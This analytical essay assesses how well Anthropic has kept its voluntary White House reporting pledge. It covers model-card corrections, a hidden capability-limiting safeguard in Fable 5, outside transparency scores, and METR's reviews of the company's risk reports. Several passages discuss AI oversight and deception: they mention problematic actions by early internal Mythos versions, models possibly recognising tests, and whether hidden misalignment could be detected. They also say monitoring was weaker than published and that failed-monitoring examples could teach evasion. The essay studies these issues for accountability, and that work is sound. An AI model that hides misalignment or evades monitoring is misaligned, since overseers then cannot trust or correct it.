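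Models that only Anthropic's staff use are further outside the pledge, because they have no public users to inform.

This leaves a gap, as Mythos Preview shows. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's systems. Six weeks later, Anthropic published the model's card, which described problematic actions by early internal versions. If the company had kept the model entirely to itself, the pledge would not have required it to disclose any of this.

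### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model had a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or the infrastructure for large training runs. Users got no notice of this, whereas Fable 5 visibly hands requests about cybersecurity or biology over to an older model.

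The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the original passage from the card. Anthropic listed three ways of limiting the model: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and retraining a small part of it. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic did tell users about the safeguard, but only in the card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, calls the disclosure a buried paragraph. A developer who read it would still not have known whether a particular bad answer came from the safeguard or the model's ordinary limits. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or make clear that it won't.

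The next day, Anthropic told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. In a longer statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees this every time.

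Anthropic reported this limitation better than the reaction suggests. The pledge calls for disclosure of significant limitations in performance, and Anthropic disclosed this one on release day, in enough detail for critics to raise specific objections. Its mistakes were mainly in the product, but it should also have disclosed such an unusual limitation in the launch announcement or on the screen, where the people affected would have seen it.

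### Corrections after release

Anthropic rewrote the passage on 11 June and recorded the change in a dated changelog at the front of the card. In the entry, it explained that the card had described an "initial version" of the safeguard and that flagged requests now go to an Opus model, but it didn't mention that the first version was invisible. Anthropic also removed the 0.03% estimate and the list of methods from the section on safeguards. It kept some of the history in the chapter on model welfare, where most people wouldn't look for it.

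On 25 June, two weeks after release, Anthropic made a second change to the Fable 5 card, lowering the alignment risk rating in the executive summary from "low" to "very low". It explained that this was to match the fuller discussion in section 2.4. A copy of the card as it stood on 11 June, Anthropic (2026), supports this explanation and makes the late change less suspicious. The summary in that copy has "low", but the second chapter already describes the risk as "very low".

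In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" because newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Its risk reports cover all its current models, so the higher rating also applies to Fable 5. The Fable 5 card, whose changelog ends on 25 June, still gives the earlier rating of "very low".

The most serious correction to a test result was in the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic first stated that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. It had actually mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on a reshuffled selection of them. The original chart showed scores on the public test set, so the model had probably already seen some of the puzzles. On release day, Anthropic replaced those scores with scores on puzzles it had not used in training.

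The day after it published the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of the findings from an outside assessment of the model's welfare by Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. Anthropic didn't explain in the changelog how the findings had differed.

Other corrections are small, and several are unfavourable to the company. A month after releasing Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic lowered the model's published score on a web-search test from 83.97% to 83.73% because of better cheating detection. It also fixed charts in the Fable 5 card that had labelled Fable's results as Mythos's. Eleven days after Opus 4.5's release, it added a paragraph to that model's card to clarify that Anthropic still did not train on the model's written reasoning.

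Overall, these changelogs count in Anthropic's favour. The errors suggest that the company assembles the cards in a hurry, but Anthropic didn't pledge to produce perfect documents, and publishing corrections is better than leaving mistakes in place or fixing them silently. Anthropic handled the hub less well, since somebody edited a page there without changing its date.

The main weakness is that the entries often leave out the text they replace. The original Opus 4.6 card (Anthropic, 2026) has its own address on the company's site, so readers can compare it with the corrected one. For Fable 5, the public record of the original safeguard depends heavily on copies that people like Willison made before the passage was replaced. Readers also can't tell from a changelog alone whether it lists every change. Anthropic could fix most of these problems by linking each card to all its earlier versions.

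### From "each new model" to "each new model family"

Anthropic has narrowed its promise about cards on the hub. In the copy dated November 2024, it promised to publish a card or addendum "with each new model release". By 28 August 2025, it was promising one "with each new model family release".

Part of the narrower wording was already in the older copy, where a section on image-based sexual abuse states that Anthropic publishes a model card only with each new family. Perhaps the company meant that a family gets a card and later members get an addendum, which is roughly how it treated Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. But the newer version states that addenda, too, are published only with a new family.

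Anthropic doesn't define "family" in the hub. If all the Claude 4 models belong to one family, Anthropic could have released everything from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8 without further documentation and still kept the promise it makes there. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 would have needed no new documentation either, despite its new ability to operate a computer. The White House pledge is stricter because it covers every significant new release in scope, regardless of family.

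So far Anthropic does not seem to have used this freedom. After August 2025 it continued to publish separate cards for new versions of existing lines, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest models. In the Fable 5 card it describes its practice differently again, as publishing a system card "with each major model release". This wording is closer to the pledge but lets the company decide what counts as major.

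## How outside assessors have judged the reporting

Anthropic has mostly published its documents on time, but a document published on time can still omit information the company promised. Several outside groups have graded the contents of its reports, giving marks that range from a perfect score to a D+. The marks vary so widely mainly because the groups assessed different documents and applied different standards.

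### The study that scores this pledge

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments, including Apple, which signed last, in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the White House text. Seven of these cover the reporting pledge. A company gets one point each for reporting its model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, effects on societal risks and results in adversarial testing.

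The evidence was the companies' own public documents up to 31 December 2024, including model cards, blog posts and usage policies. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two authors separately scored each company on each indicator, 480 pairings in all, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairings (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

That level of agreement is weaker than it sounds. Companies met a little over half of the indicators, so two people scoring at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording, which is believable, since it is unclear even which models the reporting pledge covers. They avoided having to decide which models were covered by scoring each company only on its flagship model.

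Anthropic was the only company to meet all seven reporting indicators. The average was 64%. Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia missed one each, and OpenAI missed two, those on limitations and appropriate uses. Across all eight commitments, Anthropic scored 80.0%, behind only OpenAI at 83.3%. Anthropic received four of its 24 points automatically because they concern marking AI-generated audio and images, which its models don't produce.

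Anthropic's perfect score on reporting sets it apart from most of the industry. Five companies got the point for safety evaluations and five got the point for adversarial testing, but only Anthropic and OpenAI got both. Some of the other points are easy to get. Every company reported capabilities, which it has commercial reasons to advertise, and every company except Apple listed inappropriate uses.

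The method also suits this pledge better than the other seven commitments. A company might protect its models against theft without publishing the details, and Wang and colleagues would then give it an undeserved zero. The reporting pledge is a promise to publish, so a zero means that the company broke it or that the scorers missed a document.

Anthropic's seven points came from two documents:

| Indicator | Document | What the scorers credited |
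|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Claude 3.5 addendum | Benchmark results |
| Limitations | Claude 3 card | Areas for improvement |
| Appropriate uses | Claude 3 card | Intended uses |
| Inappropriate uses | Claude 3 card | Unintended uses |
| Safety evaluations | Claude 3.5 addendum | Tests for autonomous replication and cyber risks |
| Societal risks | Claude 3.5 addendum | Tests for discrimination, stereotypes and weapons risks |
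| Adversarial testing | Claude 3.5 addendum | Multimodal red-teaming and other test results |

Three of the seven points therefore depend on the older Claude 3 card. The study's criteria require limitations to be specific to the model, not to AI in general. The Claude 3 card meets that requirement for Claude 3, but readers could not learn from it which of the old weaknesses Claude 3.5 still had. Accepting the card is defensible because the addendum relied on it, but a stricter grader could have withheld the point for limitations.

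The perfect score means that the scorers found something adequate on every item. A short passage earns the same point as a full chapter. A document released months after its model would also have counted in full if it was online by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no indicators can lose valuable information, and published their evidence so that others could build more detailed scores from it.

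Under the same rules, Anthropic would probably score seven out of seven again for Fable 5. The scorers accepted user guidelines and press releases as evidence from other companies, so Anthropic's Usage Policy and launch announcement would probably make up for the card's thin guidance on uses. The score would not reflect that this guidance has shrunk since March 2024.

An earlier check was less favourable to the industry as a whole. In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on public reporting, information sharing and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. She relied on short answers from the companies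 and didn't use a scoring system, so her article is useful mainly as a record of how things looked after one year.

Wang and colleagues also present Anthropic's commitments page as an example for other companies. They praise it for listing every commitment with the company's matching actions, but note that this doesn't prove Anthropic meets any particular standard. The praise is too generous for the reporting pledge, because neither archived copy of the page links the White House commitments to the model cards. The scorers may have read an earlier version with better links.

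### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than the White House pledge. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds its model, including the data and computing power it uses, as well as the model's capabilities and risks and how people use it. Wang and colleagues took their method from the index's 2023 edition, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects. A difference in the assessors' attitudes therefore probably doesn't explain why Anthropic does so much worse on parts of the index than in Wang and colleagues' assessment.

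The December 2025 edition relies heavily on the Claude 4 system card. The edition's first 18 indicators concern training data, and Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic points for only three of them. Anthropic earned these for describing in general terms how it gets data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, and for telling users when it trains on their conversations.

For 11 of the 15 indicators it missed, Anthropic said that some or all of the information was proprietary. It would not disclose the size of its training data, the mix of languages in it, or the main sources of the data it licenses. On licensing, it added that disclosure wouldn't necessarily make its model development more responsible. That argument is reasonable for the pledge, which never mentions training data, but it doesn't help in an index that measures transparency. Stanford gave no credit for admitting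 that the information was secret.

On the other four, Anthropic had published some information, but not enough. The Claude 4 card mentions deduplication and classification as ways of cleaning the data. Stanford CRFM withheld the point partly because the word "including" before them leaves open whether there were other methods. Anthropic had also published standards for the wellbeing of the people who label its data, but not what it pays them.

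Both studies score yes or no, but the index asks about different subjects and is stricter about what counts as an answer. For example, Wang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 credit for limitations listed in the Claude 3 card. Stanford, however, gave Claude 4 no credit for instructions for data workers that Anthropic had published in earlier research, because it was unclear whether the company still used them.

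Anthropic could therefore meet every part of the reporting pledge and still get three out of 18 on training data. The low mark is a fair criticism of its secrecy, but not evidence that it broke its promise to the White House. The index is more useful here as a warning that Anthropic's perfect score could have been lower under stricter marking. If Stanford's rule about older documents had applied to the seven reporting indicators, Anthropic could have lost the three points that came from the Claude 3 card.

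### A grade for usefulness

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the training data summaries that European Union law requires from developers of general-purpose models. Unlike the other graders, it gives separate marks for how transparent a summary is and how useful it is to readers.

AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an evaluation from 4 August, gave Anthropic's summary 56.45% (a C) for transparency and 48.92% (a D+) for usefulness. The summary scored 100% for consistency and 83.67% for correctness, but only 39.67% for completeness. The lab objected that Anthropic described the data only at a high level and named no individual dataset except Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Anthropic also didn't list the services from which it collects user data or the models it uses to generate synthetic data.

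Anthropic's scores for scraped web data show why it helps to grade usefulness separately. It got 65.27% for transparency and 24.1% for usefulness. It described its crawlers properly, which might have satisfied a yes-or-no scorer, but it didn't tell readers enough about what the crawlers had collected.

As with the Stanford index, these grades concern a document that the pledge doesn't require, so they can't settle whether Anthropic kept its word. AIAL's evaluation also gives 23 July 2026 as the publication date of Opus 5, a day before the date on the model's system card. AIAL may have made a mistake, or the difference may come from time zones. If AIAL's date is right, the card could have been a day late.

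### METR's reviews of the risk reports

All these graders worked mainly from what Anthropic chose to publish or tell them. The testing group METR has seen material that Anthropic kept from the public. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which go beyond what the pledge requires but contain arguments similar to those in the cards' safety chapters.

In March, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

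In May, METR (2026) was harsher about part of the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the published evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, before it automated the work completely.

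METR agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's report to go on. This is a serious criticism, because the report is meant to let readers check the company's reasoning.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. In it, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that a gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. No one grading Anthropic's published documents could have found the gap, because Anthropic didn't know about it either. A card can be wrong about a company's safeguards even when it accurately reports what the company believes about them.

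The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which would make good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence.

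In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

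This matters more for future models than for the ones under review, because an argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker with each release. Anthropic would then need the evidence about safeguards and alignment that METR found unconvincing.

The review was fairly lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, which counts in its favour given how critical it was.

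### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report therefore gave readers too favourable an impression, even if every statement in it was true.

The pledge's exemption for safety evaluations allows this kind of omission, and Anthropic could have made it without trying to make itself look good. Someone trying to evade monitoring would usually learn more from an example where it failed than from one where it worked. So a company that applies the exemption honestly will still tend to withhold more of its bad results than its good ones, and the pledge does nothing to correct for this.

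METR's November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

It's unclear whether that reason would fit the pledge's exemption. Protecting a commercial lead isn't responsible disclosure, but a company worried about the pace of AI could sincerely believe that helping its rivals go faster would be irresponsible. An outsider can't tell which motive led to a redaction, because the same redaction serves both. If the exemption covers anything that might help a competitor, a company could withhold almost any detailed result about AI research.

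The missing evidence bears on a current disagreement between Anthropic and METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can read both positions but can't examine much of the evidence that would help them choose.

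METR's terms partly solve the problem. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic could do the same for system cards, with an outside reader checking whether the omissions would change a reasonable person's view. This would help protect sensitive details and be more trustworthy than letting Anthropic alone decide what to omit.

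Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied directly to the October review. That month, in a public exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included the company's extensive reports and cards in a list of safety measures that had cost it commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these measures were costly but thought other considerations had compelled Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei's defence is fair about the company's effort, but it doesn't address METR's complaint, which was about whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

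The closest thing to a practical response came on 15 October, five days before the October review, when Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the arrangement. Anthropic has no veto over whether the team publishes its risk analysis, but the November redactions show that METR may not be free to publish the evidence behind its conclusions.
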